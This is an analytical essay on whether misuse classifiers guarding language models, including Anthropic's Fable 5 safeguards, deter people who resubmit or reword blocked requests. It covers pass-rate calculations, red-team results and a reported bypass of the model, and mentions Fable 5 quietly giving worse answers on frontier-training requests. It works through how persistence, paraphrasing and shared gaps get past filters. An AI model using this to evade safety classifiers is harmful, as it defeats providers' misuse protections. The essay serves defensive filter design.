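# Do probabilistic misuse filters deter people who can resubmit?

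## What a misuse filter does, and what it means to resubmit

A misuse filter is a classifier, separate from the main AI model, that blocks requests or answers that look like misuse. Companies that sell access to large language models run these filters because abilities with good uses can also be misused. For example, a model that can find flaws in software can help people repair it or break into it. The companies also train the main model to refuse dangerous requests, but that training sometimes fails, so a filter adds a check that doesn't depend on the main model refusing.

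A person whose request the filter blocks can usually send it again. How much protection remains depends on whether the filter would make the same decision again, how much rewording changes that decision, how burdensome each attempt is, and how people react to a refusal.

These questions now affect when new models reach the public. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), disclosed the pause on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes the explanation that the classifiers "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Amodei's essay also announced a delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's next model.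 Press reports treated the two decisions as one, but the training delay has other purposes. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, lists them as tighter security around the model's weights and better alignment.

### From request to score to decision

The classifier gives each text x a score s(x), which can be scaled from 0 to 1. A higher score means misuse is more likely. The provider sets a threshold t, and the filter blocks any text with a score at or above t. Lowering t catches more misuse but also blocks more legitimate requests, called false positives.

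Providers can choose the threshold by deciding how many false positives they will tolerate. In most of the experiments in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper from Anthropic, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set thresholds so that a classifier refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They then tested how much harmful material still got past the classifier.

The final system works in two stages. A linear probe, a very small classifier that reuses the main model's internal activations, scores every exchange while the model generates its answer. The probe averages its score over successive tokens (the word fragments a model produces), so one odd word does not trigger a block. If the probe's score passes a first threshold, the system runs a larger classifier and combines the two raw scores, weighting the probe at 0.55 and the larger classifier at 0.45. Only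 the combined score can produce a block. For instance, a raw score of 2 from the probe and −1 from the classifier combine to 0.65, which the logistic function converts to about 0.66 on a scale from 0 to 1. The system uses little compute because the larger classifier runs on only about 5.5% of traffic.

### Claude Fable 5 and its safety margin

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (using one model's answers to train a competitor). When a classifier fires, a weaker model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch) answers instead of Fable 5. Anthropic calls this a fallback. It is still a block, because the user does not get access to Fable 5's abilities for that request. API customers have to switch fallback on. Otherwise, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, their software receives a response that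 marks the refusal and usually names the policy area.

Users see a notice when a fallback happens. Fable 5 at first gave worse answers to requests about training frontier models without any notice. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* describes the backlash that led Anthropic to make those fallbacks visible too. A visible block lets honest users see what went wrong, but it also lets attackers know that the attempt failed and that another may be worth making.

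Anthropic sets the classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) calls these requests the "safety margin" and says the margin is larger than in any earlier launch. In a companion post on cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories. The classifiers are meant to block all prohibited use, such as writing ransomware, and all high-risk dual use, such as developing exploits, which security professionals also do for legitimate reasons. They also block a large fraction of low-risk dual use, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, which makes up most of the margin. Benign work such as debugging and patching should pass, but some of it falls within the margin and is blocked by mistake.

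The margin matters for anyone who retries, because an attempt that barely gets past the filter tends to unlock something harmless. Anthropic interprets the first widely noticed bypass of Fable 5 this way. Amazon researchers had found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, demonstrate an exploit. The US government imposed export controls on 12 June, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone until 1 July. Anthropic found in its own tests that several weaker models could produce the same results, so it concluded that the bypass had unlocked only behavior within the margin. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but produces more false positives in routine coding.

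The margin can also shrink. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's testing. The engineers rewrote the rules that define allowed and blocked content, built new training data from the new rules and retrained the classifier, rather than only moving a threshold.

### What the published figures measure

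The best-known figure from Cunningham and colleagues is a refusal rate of 0.05%, or one query in 2,000. They measured it on queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5 between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026, in a shadow deployment, where a filter scores live traffic without affecting users. The rate reflects the burden on ordinary users, since nearly all traffic is legitimate and most of those refusals are probably false positives. It does not show what share of harmful requests the filter catches. Cunningham and colleagues compare it with 0.38% for the original Constitutional Classifiers of 2025, which somewhat overstates the improvement, because their own rebuilt version of the older design refused only 0.073% of queries.

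Fable 5's rate looks far higher, with safeguards that trigger in just under 5% of sessions, according to Anthropic. The two percentages cannot be compared directly, because a session can hold many queries and counts if even one of them falls back, but Fable 5's margin is certainly wider.

The robustness figures come from red-teaming, in which people attack a system to test it. Participants in a bounty programme spent an estimated 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts against the production system. They looked for a single strategy that would draw detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues count a strategy as a high-risk vulnerability if it draws answers to more than five of the eight, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The participants found one, after 30 hours of work. No strategy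 drew answers with that much detail to all eight questions.

These numbers measure how hard it is to discover a general technique, not the pass rate, p, which is the chance that one submission of a harmful request gets through. Dividing one vulnerability by 198,000 attempts gives 0.005 per thousand, but an attempt that extracted a single answer would not count as a vulnerability, and a technique may work many times once somebody has found it. The best probe's miss rate, in the same paper, is closer to a pass rate. Used alone, the probe missed roughly 1.4% of about 7,000 recorded attack exchanges. But these were old attempts, so the attackers had no chance to adapt to the probe.

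The result also depends on who was attacking. The bounty participants found no universal jailbreak (a technique that gets past the safeguards across a whole domain) for the two-stage system that preceded the production version. Expert red-teamers outside the programme did find some, using automated tools and substantial effort.

### Three meanings of "probabilistic"

People call misuse filters probabilistic for three different reasons, and only some of them help a person who tries again.

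If a classifier is well calibrated, about seven in ten texts that score 0.7 are misuse. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter blocks a text with that score every time anyone sends it, so the text does not have a 30% chance of getting through. A filter that always makes the same decision on the same input is deterministic, even if its scores express uncertainty about what the text is for.

A stochastic filter can make different decisions on identical submissions. For some requests p lies strictly between 0 and 1, so repetition weakens the filter. One possible source of the variation is the use of a language model as a judge, which reads the request and writes a verdict. Language models generate text by drawing each word at random from a set of probabilities, so a judge that gives "harmful" a probability of 80% will let the request through about one time in five. Always taking the most likely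 word, or using the probability itself as the score, removes this source of randomness.

Rounding is a smaller source of variation. Computers round the results of additions, so a sum can depend on the order in which the numbers are added. Servers process many users' requests together in batches of changing size, which can alter that order and shift the last digits of a score. The shift changes the decision only when the score is already almost exactly at the threshold.

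The main model also adds variation. The classifiers that Cunningham and colleagues built score the answer as well as the request, and the main model normally samples its answer, so submitting the same request twice can give the classifier two different texts to score. Even a deterministic classifier can then block one submission and allow the other, which looks to the user like a stochastic filter. The main model's own refusals, which Anthropic lists separately from classifier blocks, can also vary because of sampling.

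**Checking a random sample of traffic.** A provider may run an expensive check on only a fraction q of requests. If the check blocks a harmful request with probability b, the pass rate is p = 1 − qb. Even a perfect check applied to a tenth of traffic lets through nine in ten harmful requests, so sampling is better suited to reviewing traffic afterwards than to blocking it. Neither of the systems above samples at random. Fable 5's classifiers run on every request. The second stage in Constitutional Classifiers++ handles a small share of traffic, but the probe's score determines which exchanges reach it, and resending the same exchange does not trigger a new random selection.

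A published success rate is an average over many requests, so it may not show whether a filter always misses certain wordings or occasionally misses any wording. Anthropic's improved classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. If the remaining cases are particular wordings that the classifier always misses, repeating a blocked wording is useless and the attacker has to find one of the exceptions. If every wording instead has a small chance of getting through on each submission, the attacker can keep resubmitting the same one until it does.

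### Unchanged and reworded requests

An unchanged resubmission repeats the same input. It can succeed only if something in the system varies, so a deterministic filter will block it again. A reworded resubmission is a new input with a new score, so it may pass either a deterministic or a probabilistic filter.

In practice, "the same input" covers more than the words a person types. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the checks cover everything the model reads, including memory, files and search results, so a message repeated in a longer conversation is a different input. Anthropic is also factoring "account trust signals" into its safeguards, according to *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, so two people might send identical text and get different results. Retraining a classifier, as happened with the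 biology one in August, also changes the filter. A user who sees only the outcomes could easily mistake the effects of these differences for randomness.

Anthropic seems to expect its filter's decisions to be fairly stable. For customers who use automatic fallback, its interface sends later turns of a blocked conversation straight to the weaker model for about an hour, to avoid an attempt that Anthropic says "would predictably be declined again". This evidence is indirect because it concerns conversations that still contain the blocked text, and it does not measure how often an identical request gets a different decision.

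Anthropic tells users who return to Fable 5 after a fallback that editing their previous message often helps. The advice is meant for people whose requests were flagged by mistake, but anyone can follow it. However, disguising a request heavily enough to evade a filter may make the answer worse. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two evasion techniques to a set of hard science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other.

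### Prevention and deterrence

A filter prevents misuse when it makes a harmful request fail, and deters misuse when a person doesn't try or gives up after failing. It can do one without the other. A weak filter with an intimidating reputation may deter people it could not have stopped, and the same people may attack a strong filter every day because they lose nothing by failing. Prevention is also much easier to observe, since a provider can count the requests it blocked but not the ones people decided against sending.

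The red-teaming evidence is almost entirely about prevention rather than deterrence. Bounty hunters work for a reward, so the hours they spend don't show how soon an unpaid person would lose interest. One of Anthropic's internal tests of Fable 5 uses an automated attacker, which can't be discouraged and works for up to 400 turns, restarting and rewinding whenever the filter blocks it.

Anthropic's stated goal lies somewhere between the two. It considers it likely impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks, and wants any that remain to be "sufficiently slow and costly" for the company to detect them before attackers use them at scale. Its draft scale for rating jailbreaks likewise gives a technique that needs many retries a lower ease-of-use score than one that works on the first or second try. Extra time, effort or expense can deter people, but only if they notice it and mind it. The block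 itself is a small penalty. The sender loses an attempt and, if the block comes before any output, pays the normal price for a request in biology and two other categories but nothing for one in cybersecurity. A ban is a different kind of penalty because it takes away the account the sender would use for the next attempt.

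## Sending the same request again

Suppose a block costs a person nothing beyond the failed attempt, and the person keeps sending the same request. A stochastic filter lets each submission through with probability p and blocks it with probability 1 − p. If every submission gets a fresh, independent draw, the filter blocks all N of them with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one pass is therefore

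1 − (1 − p)^N

At a pass rate of 5%, a person has a slightly better than even chance of success within 14 submissions and a 95% chance within 59. At 1%, reaching the same chances takes 69 and 299 submissions.

| Pass rate per submission | Submissions for an even chance | Submissions for a 95% chance | Average number until the first pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 14 | 5 |
| 5% | 14 | 59 | 20 |
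| 1% | 69 | 299 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 | 1,000 |

If each submission has a small chance p of passing the filter, a person needs about 0.7/p submissions for an even chance of getting one through and about 3/p for a 95% chance. Cutting p to a fifth means they must send about five times as many requests for the same chance of success. That might exhaust somebody who types each one by hand, but somebody using a script can send hundreds with little effort.

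A deterministic filter that wrongly allows 5% of harmful requests allows the same ones every time, and it always blocks the other 95% unless somebody changes them. If 100 people each send a different harmful request, either kind of filter lets about five of them through on the first try. After 59 tries each, the stochastic filter has let through about 95 people, if all their requests have the same pass rate, while the deterministic filter has still let through only about five.

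A test that sends each harmful request once would give both filters the same score. The tester has to repeat requests to tell the filters apart, and the formula gives the number of repeats needed. If a stochastic filter blocks the same request all 59 times it is sent, the tester can be 95% confident that the request's pass rate is below 5%. Showing that the rate is below 1% with the same confidence takes 299 blocks in a row. With a deterministic filter, one submission is enough to show whether that exact request gets through.

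### How often classifiers change their decisions

Several recent studies sent the same input to a classifier more than once. In *Same Attack, Different Judge*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared language models acting as judges with purpose-built classifiers. They report that Jev, a commercial classifier that returns probabilities for preset questions instead of writing a verdict, sometimes gives different answers to the same input.

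The flip rate is how often two identical submissions get different decisions, and it differs from the pass rate. If a request passes with probability p, its flip rate is 2p(1 − p). A filter that gave every harmful request a 5% chance of passing would therefore have a flip rate of 9.5%.

In practice, verdicts flip mostly on close calls. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare two answers to each of 50 prompts, ten times each, at temperature 0 (the setting at which a model always picks its most likely next word). On average, two runs on the same prompt disagreed 6.4% of the time. On 40 of the prompts the verdict was the same all ten times, while on the other ten about a third of the pairs of runs disagreed. The task was to pick the better answer, not to detect misuse, so the clustering carries over to misuse filters but the rates do not.

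*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports a test in which Jev, a score-based classifier, marked the same set of chemistry answers five times. In one version of the test, 2.9% of its decisions changed at least once. Across all versions, decisions changed only in cases whose average score was within 0.1 of the 0.5 threshold. If misuse filters behave the same way, resubmitting a request to a nearly deterministic filter helps only when the request is borderline.

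The main model's own refusals can vary more. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful prompts to four small open models under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed (the number that fixes a computer's sequence of random draws). A language model classed each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model tested, 18% to 28% of the prompts received answers in more than one class. Even at temperature 0, about 5% to 12% changed class across five seeds, although some of those changes came from the model that classed the answers. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable, and requests about self-harm were the most stable. Larsen suggests that models are less consistent where the boundary of harm is unclear. If so, repetition may help least with the most plainly dangerous requests.

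### The earlier case for randomness

Much of the research on random classifiers concerns images. An attacker changes a picture slightly so that a person still sees a cat but the classifier labels it as something else. For several years, many researchers thought that randomness made this harder. Xie and colleagues wrote in a 2018 paper that "Randomization makes the network much more robust to adversarial images". The reasoning was that attackers usually search step by step, keeping each small change that brings the classifier closer to a mistake. Random noise makes that feedback unreliable, and the finished picture has to fool the classifier under noise the attacker cannot predict.

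In *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples*, Sharad, Marson and colleagues (2020) added random noise to every pixel of an image before classifying it. This improved accuracy against attackers who did not know about the defence. Attackers with full knowledge still defeated it, but they needed more steps or larger changes to the image.

Sharad and colleagues' scoring rules, however, excluded resubmission. An attacker could enter only one altered version of each original picture, because they did not want to reward someone for presenting "the same" sample repeatedly. The rule is sensible for counting distinct weaknesses, but it removes the advantage that randomness gives someone who can retry. Their own measurements show that advantage. Each altered picture either always fooled the classifier or never did when there was no noise, but many fooled it some of the time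 once noise was added.

### Why repetition favors a fixed classifier

In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023), Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues quote the statement by Xie and colleagues and argue against it. They study an attacker who submits the same input repeatedly and needs only one wrong answer. They call the resulting weakness the "Nag Factor", a term from research on children who keep asking their parents for something.

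The proof compares a stochastic classifier with a fixed copy of itself. Applied to a misuse filter, it goes as follows.

1. The stochastic filter blocks a harmful request with probability b = 1 − p on each submission. It blocks N independent submissions in a row with probability b^N.
2. To make the fixed copy, the provider draws the random numbers once and uses the same ones for every later decision.
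3. The chance that this single draw blocks the request is also b. If it does, the filter blocks all N submissions, because nothing changes between them.
4. Since b is at most 1, b^N is never larger than b. For any request that sometimes passes and sometimes fails, it is smaller as soon as N is 2 or more.

With p = 5%, the stochastic filter has a 49% chance of blocking all 14 submissions, and the fixed copy has a 95% chance. The two are equally safe against someone who tries only once.

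The result is an average over the possible draws, so it does not hold for every individual request. In 5% of cases, the single draw allows the request, and the fixed copy then allows it every time it is resent. The stochastic filter would have been safer for that request. The proof also doesn't cover people who change their request after a block.

Lucas and colleagues tested the effect on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. They used a defence called randomized smoothing, which adds different random noise to several copies of a picture, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each test picture and divided the results into groups, each representing one decision by the defence. They compared this stochastic version with a fixed version that used the same noise every time. As they allowed the attacker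 more attempts, the stochastic version's accuracy fell below that of the fixed version, which stayed level. This happened even when each decision combined 100 noisy copies, as in the original method.

A fixed classifier might be easier for skilled attackers to beat because it doesn't change between attempts. Lucas and colleagues tested this by making fixed versions of three published defences and attacking them with full knowledge of how they worked. Randomized smoothing was about equally robust in its random and fixed versions once each decision combined at least five noisy copies of the input, and a second defence showed almost no difference. The third defence adds noise to a picture and then cleans it with an image-generating model. Its accuracy under attack fell from 88% with fresh noise to 67% with a single fixed noise pattern. Alternating between two fixed patterns raised accuracy to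 83%, and using three matched the original.

These experiments date from 2023 and concern pictures, so the percentages are weak evidence about misuse filters for text. The proof is easier to apply to text, because it relies only on independent draws and a person who needs one success.

### Two deterministic defences from 2026

Two more recent papers chose deterministic designs for this reason. Both protect image classifiers against people who learn from their outputs.

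*Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) distorts the scores a classifier reports, so that an attacker who changes a picture step by step cannot tell whether a change helped. For each true score, the defence reports either a high or a low version, and only the high version moves in the same direction as the true score. In their proofs, Fu and colleagues choose between the two at random, which is easier to analyze. For actual use they recommend a deterministic rule, because with a random choice an attacker could resend the same picture until both versions appear and then know which is which.

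They give the average number of queries needed to see both outcomes as 1 + 1/(p(1 − p)), where p is the chance of the high version. At p = 0.5 this comes to 5. The formula is too high by 2. The first query always shows one outcome. If that outcome is the high version, which happens with probability p, the low one takes another 1/(1 − p) queries on average, and otherwise the high one takes another 1/p. The total is

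1 + p/(1 − p) + (1 − p)/p = 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1

The correct average at p = 0.5 is therefore 3, so the weakness is slightly worse than Fu and colleagues calculated. If a misuse filter passes a request 5% of the time, a person would see both a pass and a block after about 20 submissions on average, and would then know that repetition can work.

The deterministic rule protected almost as well as the random one. In tests on 1,000 pictures with one of the classifiers, accuracy under the most damaging attack was 60.9% for the deterministic version and 61.3% for the random one. None of the attacks tried relied on resubmitting the same picture, so if anything the comparison favored the random version.

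Ullah and Khojasteh (2026), in *ADS-C*, try to stop people from training a copy of a classifier on its answers by altering the probabilities it returns while leaving its top answer unchanged. An optional variant allows the top answer to change on a random share of inputs, which damages the copy further. They use a fixed seed to decide once per input whether it belongs to that share, because otherwise someone could send an input many times, average the answers and recover the original signal. The drawback is that the same inputs get wrong answers every time, though Ullah and Khojasteh consider this arguably better than inconsistent answers. The choice is harder for a misuse filter, because a permanent error can mean that a harmful request always passes.

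### Reusable gaps and repeated luck

The best argument for a stochastic filter is that a deterministic filter's errors are permanent. Once a person finds a wording that a deterministic filter allows, it works every time and for everybody who learns of it. Someone who gets past a stochastic filter by luck gets one answer and no advantage on the next request.

A hypothetical long task requires the model to answer ten harmful questions, so ten requests must get past the filter. If a probabilistic filter passes 5% of submissions, each question takes 20 submissions on average, and each such task takes 200. If a deterministic filter instead has a reusable gap that takes 500 submissions to find, each task takes only ten submissions once the gap is found.

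| Tasks completed | Stochastic filter, p = 5% | Deterministic filter with a reusable gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 510 |
| 2 | 400 | 520 |
| 3 | 600 | 530 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 600 |

For one or two tasks, a person needs fewer submissions to get past the stochastic filter than the deterministic one. From the third task onward, the stochastic filter requires more in total. The difference grows when people share the gaps they find. If 100 people each want to do one task, they need 20,000 submissions in total against the stochastic filter, but 1,500 against the deterministic filter if the person who finds the gap tells the others.

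The crossover depends on the pass rate, p. At p = 1%, a task takes 1,000 submissions through the stochastic filter, so finding the gap saves submissions from the first task. At p = 20%, a task takes only 50, and finding the gap doesn't reduce the total until the thirteenth task. These figures assume that a person can retry a blocked step without losing the earlier ones. If every block meant starting again from the first question, the chance of ten passes in a row at p = 5% would be about one in ten trillion.

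Theoretical work also supports randomness. In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) treat attack and defence as a game and show that some randomized classifier can outperform any deterministic one. An attacker can tailor an input to a fixed classifier, but has to compromise when several are possible. On CIFAR-10, their randomized defence kept 55% accuracy under a strong attack, against 42% for a standard method that trains the classifier on attacked pictures. These figures count one decision per picture, so they don't contradict Lucas and colleagues. Randomness that helps against a single attempt can still weaken the defence when the attacker has fifty.

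The argument from reusable gaps has two weaknesses. First, a stochastic filter can have gaps too. If some wording passes 90% of the time, a person who finds it can reuse and share it almost as easily as a gap in a deterministic filter. The comparison above favors randomness only if no such wording exists or if it is much harder to find. Second, providers can close gaps they know about, and they are more likely to learn of a technique that many people share. Anthropic, for example, trained a new classifier after Amazon researchers reported their bypass of Fable 5. When a request passes a stochastic filter only by chance, the provider has no particular wording to fix.

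The stochastic filter leaves more evidence than a filter with a known gap. A task that takes 200 submissions produces about 190 blocks, while a person using the gap produces none. Those blocks would matter if the provider sanctioned users for flagged requests, but here a failed attempt has no consequences.

Randomness in the filter helps anyone who needs a single answer and most people with only one or two tasks. It seems to favor the defender more against organized groups that would reuse and share what they find. A provider worried about a single catastrophic answer, such as one about a biological weapon, should therefore care more about repeated requests than about how much effort the tenth task takes.

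### Remedies for random decisions

A provider can keep a random method but make its draws repeatable by fixing the seed. Lucas and colleagues used the same noise for every picture, while Ullah and Khojasteh made a separate draw for each input and reused it. Either way, an unchanged resubmission gets the same decision. The provider can also rotate through a few fixed draws, as Lucas and colleagues did with two or three noise patterns. If each of three draws has a 5% chance of letting a request through, a person who repeats the request has at most a 14% chance of ever succeeding, however many times they send it.

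A fixed seed does not remove the small variation from rounding and changing batch sizes. A provider that wants a strictly deterministic filter may also need code like that released with Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the programmer Willison describes as a remedy.

The filter can judge each submission several times and follow the majority. If a single judgement wrongly allows a request 5% of the time, a majority of three allows it 0.73% of the time and a majority of five 0.12%. An even chance of getting the request through then takes 96 submissions with three judgements and about 600 with five, compared with 14 with one. This helps only with requests that a single judgement blocks more than half the time. If a single judgement allows a harmful request 60% of the time, a majority of five allows it 68% of the time.

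The extra judgements cost money and take time. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) estimates that when a language model compares answers to ordinary tasks, on average a majority of 11 judgements matches the verdict of 50 with 95% probability. Some randomness remains even with many judgements, which is why the 100-copy version of randomized smoothing still did worse than its fixed counterpart when requests were repeated.

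A stricter rule blocks a request if any of several judgements flags it. If the judgements are independent, using two cuts a 5% pass rate to 0.25% but nearly doubles the false positive rate.

A provider can also combine voting with a fixed seed by drawing the random numbers once, keeping them, and returning the majority vote of the resulting classifiers. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues, 2024) proves that this can make a randomized classifier deterministic while preserving its robustness. In the paper's experiments, applying the procedure to an existing image defence improved its robustness against several attacks.

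The provider can store its decision on each request and repeat it when the same request returns. This makes a stochastic filter deterministic for repeated requests, but it also makes the filter's errors permanent. At a pass rate of 5%, one harmful request in 20 is allowed the first time and every time after that.

Storing only the blocks avoids this. A request that passes gets a new random decision next time, while a blocked request stays blocked. The chance that a given request passes twice in a row is one in 400. This removes both the benefit of repetition and the reusable gap, at least for unchanged requests. It also harms legitimate users, because a single false positive becomes permanent. If an automated service sends the same harmless request 1,000 times and the filter wrongly blocks 0.1% of submissions, there is a 63% chance that the request will end up permanently blocked. A time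 limit on stored blocks would reduce that harm. Anthropic's automatic fallback works somewhat like this, since it keeps a blocked conversation on the weaker model for about an hour.

Stored decisions and per-input seeds both depend on recognizing a repeated input. If the provider looks up the exact text, changing a single character produces a new entry and a new draw, so the repetition formula applies again to anyone who makes a trivial edit before each attempt. The provider can ignore differences in spacing or capitalization, but it cannot list every paraphrase in advance.

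A seed shared by all inputs is somewhat more resistant to rewording. The filter uses the same random numbers for the reworded request, so the person does not get a completely fresh draw, although the new text may still receive a different score. Combining judgements also still works when the request is reworded, because it lowers the pass rate of each usually blocked version. With a majority of five, a version that would pass a single judgement 5% of the time passes 0.12% of the time, whether or not it has been submitted before.

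Even without randomness, a filter's verdict can change with the wording. *Style Over Substance* (2026) tested whether eight safety judges changed their verdicts when the presentation of an AI answer changed but its content did not. The changes flipped 19.9% of one judge's verdicts, 0.4% to 3.5% of others', and none of another's. Human reviewers checked 100 of the flips and confirmed that 90 were errors by the judge.

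## Sending a reworded request

Even against a deterministic filter, a person can retry a blocked request by rewording it, because the filter scores each wording separately. The person usually can't predict which wordings will score below the threshold, so to them the results look much like a stochastic filter's random decisions.

Suppose a filter allows 5% of the wordings someone might think of for a request. If the person picks one at random each time, regardless of earlier results, every try has a 5% chance of passing, and the formula for identical tries applies. The pass rate, p, now depends on the person as well as the filter, because someone better at rewording has a higher p against the same filter.

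Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, measured how much wording affects six open-weight filters. A language model paraphrased chatbot answers and discarded any paraphrase that changed the meaning. Among answers that a filter had confidently rated unsafe, between 36% and 75%, depending on the filter, had at least one paraphrase that the same filter rated safe. Among answers it had confidently rated safe, fewer than 1% had a paraphrase that it rated unsafe. An answer counted if even one of its paraphrases changed the rating, so these percentages are not pass rates for a single try. The test covered answers rather than requests, and the unsafe group seems to have been small, given round figures such as 50% and 75%.

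Pinneri and Louizos then trained the filters to give all paraphrases of an answer similar scores, which cut the average share of changed verdicts by 45% to 81%. A simpler version of the training often cut it further, but seemingly by pushing the filters towards rating everything as safe, which would make them more consistent but less protective.

### When tries are not independent

The formula assumes that earlier tries don't affect the chance of the next one. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, make the same assumption and note that it excludes anyone who adapts to earlier results. A person who learns from each block may become more likely to pass on later tries, and the formula would then underestimate their chances.

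Two nearly identical wordings tend to get similar scores, so if the filter blocks one, it will probably block the other. Fifty tries that differ by a word or two may give someone only about the same chance of getting through as a few independent tries.

Someone with a limited supply of wordings can also avoid repeating failures. If exactly one of 20 wordings passes a deterministic filter, trying each once guarantees success within 20 tries. Picking wordings at random, with repeats, succeeds within 20 tries only 64% of the time.

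### Pass rates differ between requests

Some harmful requests pass much more easily than others, so applying the average pass rate to every request overestimates how many will pass after repeated tries. If half of them pass 18% of the time and the other half never pass, the average is 9%. At that rate, nearly all requests would pass within 100 tries, but in fact no more than half can. The error follows from Jensen's inequality, as *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) notes for repeated tries at reasoning problems. Extra tries soon stop helping with requests that pass easily, so a high pass rate on some requests cannot make up for a very low one on others.

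In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) sent each of 100 harmful requests to two small Llama 2 models 49 times at each of several randomness settings. The success rate of a single try stayed near 20% except at the highest settings, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose with randomness. Many requests became less likely to succeed on any one try, while others went from almost no chance to a small one, which is enough when somebody can try 49 times.

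Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, describe the variation with a Beta distribution, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Each request has its own pass rate, p, which stays the same on every try. Two positive numbers, α and β, set the shape of the curve:

- α determines how many requests have pass rates close to zero. A smaller α means more of them.
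- β determines how many have high pass rates. A larger β means fewer of them.
- The average pass rate is α/(α + β).

The share of requests still blocked after N tries is

β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + N − 1)/(α + β + N − 1)

For large N, the share of requests still blocked after N tries is close to C × N^(−α), where C is a constant that depends on α and β. These requests mostly have pass rates below about 1/N. In a Beta distribution, the share of requests with pass rates below a small number x is roughly proportional to x^α, so replacing x with 1/N gives N^(−α).

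The chance that any single request is still blocked falls exponentially, which is much faster. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, prove that the average over requests follows the slower pattern only if enough requests have pass rates near zero. They use this to explain an exception in earlier data on repeated attempts. Every request eventually succeeded against one model, Llama 3 8B, and the overall success rate against it rose faster than the pattern predicts.

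### A worked example

Feng and colleagues use α = 0.4 and β = 4 in a simulation that checks their method, so these values do not describe a measured system. With these values, the average pass rate is 0.4/4.4, or about 9%. The share still blocked is 4/4.4 after one attempt, 4/4.4 × 5/5.4 after two, 4/4.4 × 5/5.4 × 6/6.4 after three, and so on.

| Tries per request | Share passed if pass rates vary | Share passed if every request has a 9% pass rate |
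|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 41% | 61% |
| 100 | 74% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 89% | over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 96% | over 99.9% |

Two filters that each let through 9% of harmful requests on the first try can therefore differ greatly in how many they let through after 100 tries. In the varied case, about 15% of requests have pass rates above 20% and usually get through within a few tries. Another 12% have pass rates below 0.1% and account for most of the requests still blocked after 1,000 tries.

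A request that has already failed N times has, on average, an α/(α + β + N) chance of passing next time. In this example, the chance is 9% on the first try, 2.8% after ten blocks and 0.4% after 100. The chance falls because the easier requests have already passed, not because the filter has become stricter. A long run of blocks is therefore evidence that a request is one of the hard ones. If every request had a 9% chance on each try, the person would learn nothing new from the hundredth block.

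### Predicting 1,000 tries from 100

Feng and colleagues tested the model on 159 harmful requests. They combined three automated attack methods, two target models and two judges into 12 setups. For each setup they made 10,000 attempts per request, so they knew the true success rate at 1,000 tries. They then used their method to predict that rate from a random 100 of those attempts per request.

The method fits α to the 100 outcomes and extends the curve from the success rate already observed. If 30% of requests are still blocked after 100 tries and α is 0.4, about 12% should be blocked after 1,000. Its predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the baseline. The baseline applied the formula for identical tries to each request's observed success rate, so it treats a request that failed 100 times as one that can never succeed. In one setup the true success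 rate was 88%; the baseline predicted 65% and the Beta method predicted 89%.

The Beta distribution fitted the data acceptably in nine of the 12 setups. Feng and colleagues attribute the poor fits in the other three to an unusually large number of requests that almost always or almost never succeeded. The model's largest error was an estimate of 82.5% when the true value was 88.6%, and they report that its other errors also tend to be underestimates.

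The basic model also predicts that every request passes eventually. Some requests may never pass, so Feng and colleagues offer an extension in which a fixed share of requests always fails and the success rate levels off below 100%. That share is hard to measure because, after 100 blocks in a row, a tester can be 95% confident only that the request's pass rate is below about 3%.

First-try success was a poor predictor of success after many tries. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack method had a first-try success rate of about 15%, compared with about 27% for another, as estimated from the fitted values. The first method overtook the second by the fifteenth try. After 1,000 tries, it had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the second.

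### Why the average number of tries can be infinite

A request with pass rate p takes 1/p tries on average. The average over all requests is the sum of the shares still blocked after 0, 1, 2 and more tries. The share still blocked after N tries falls like N^(−α), so the average is infinite when α is 1 or less, even though every request in the basic model eventually passes. If α is above 1, the average is (α + β − 1)/(α − 1).

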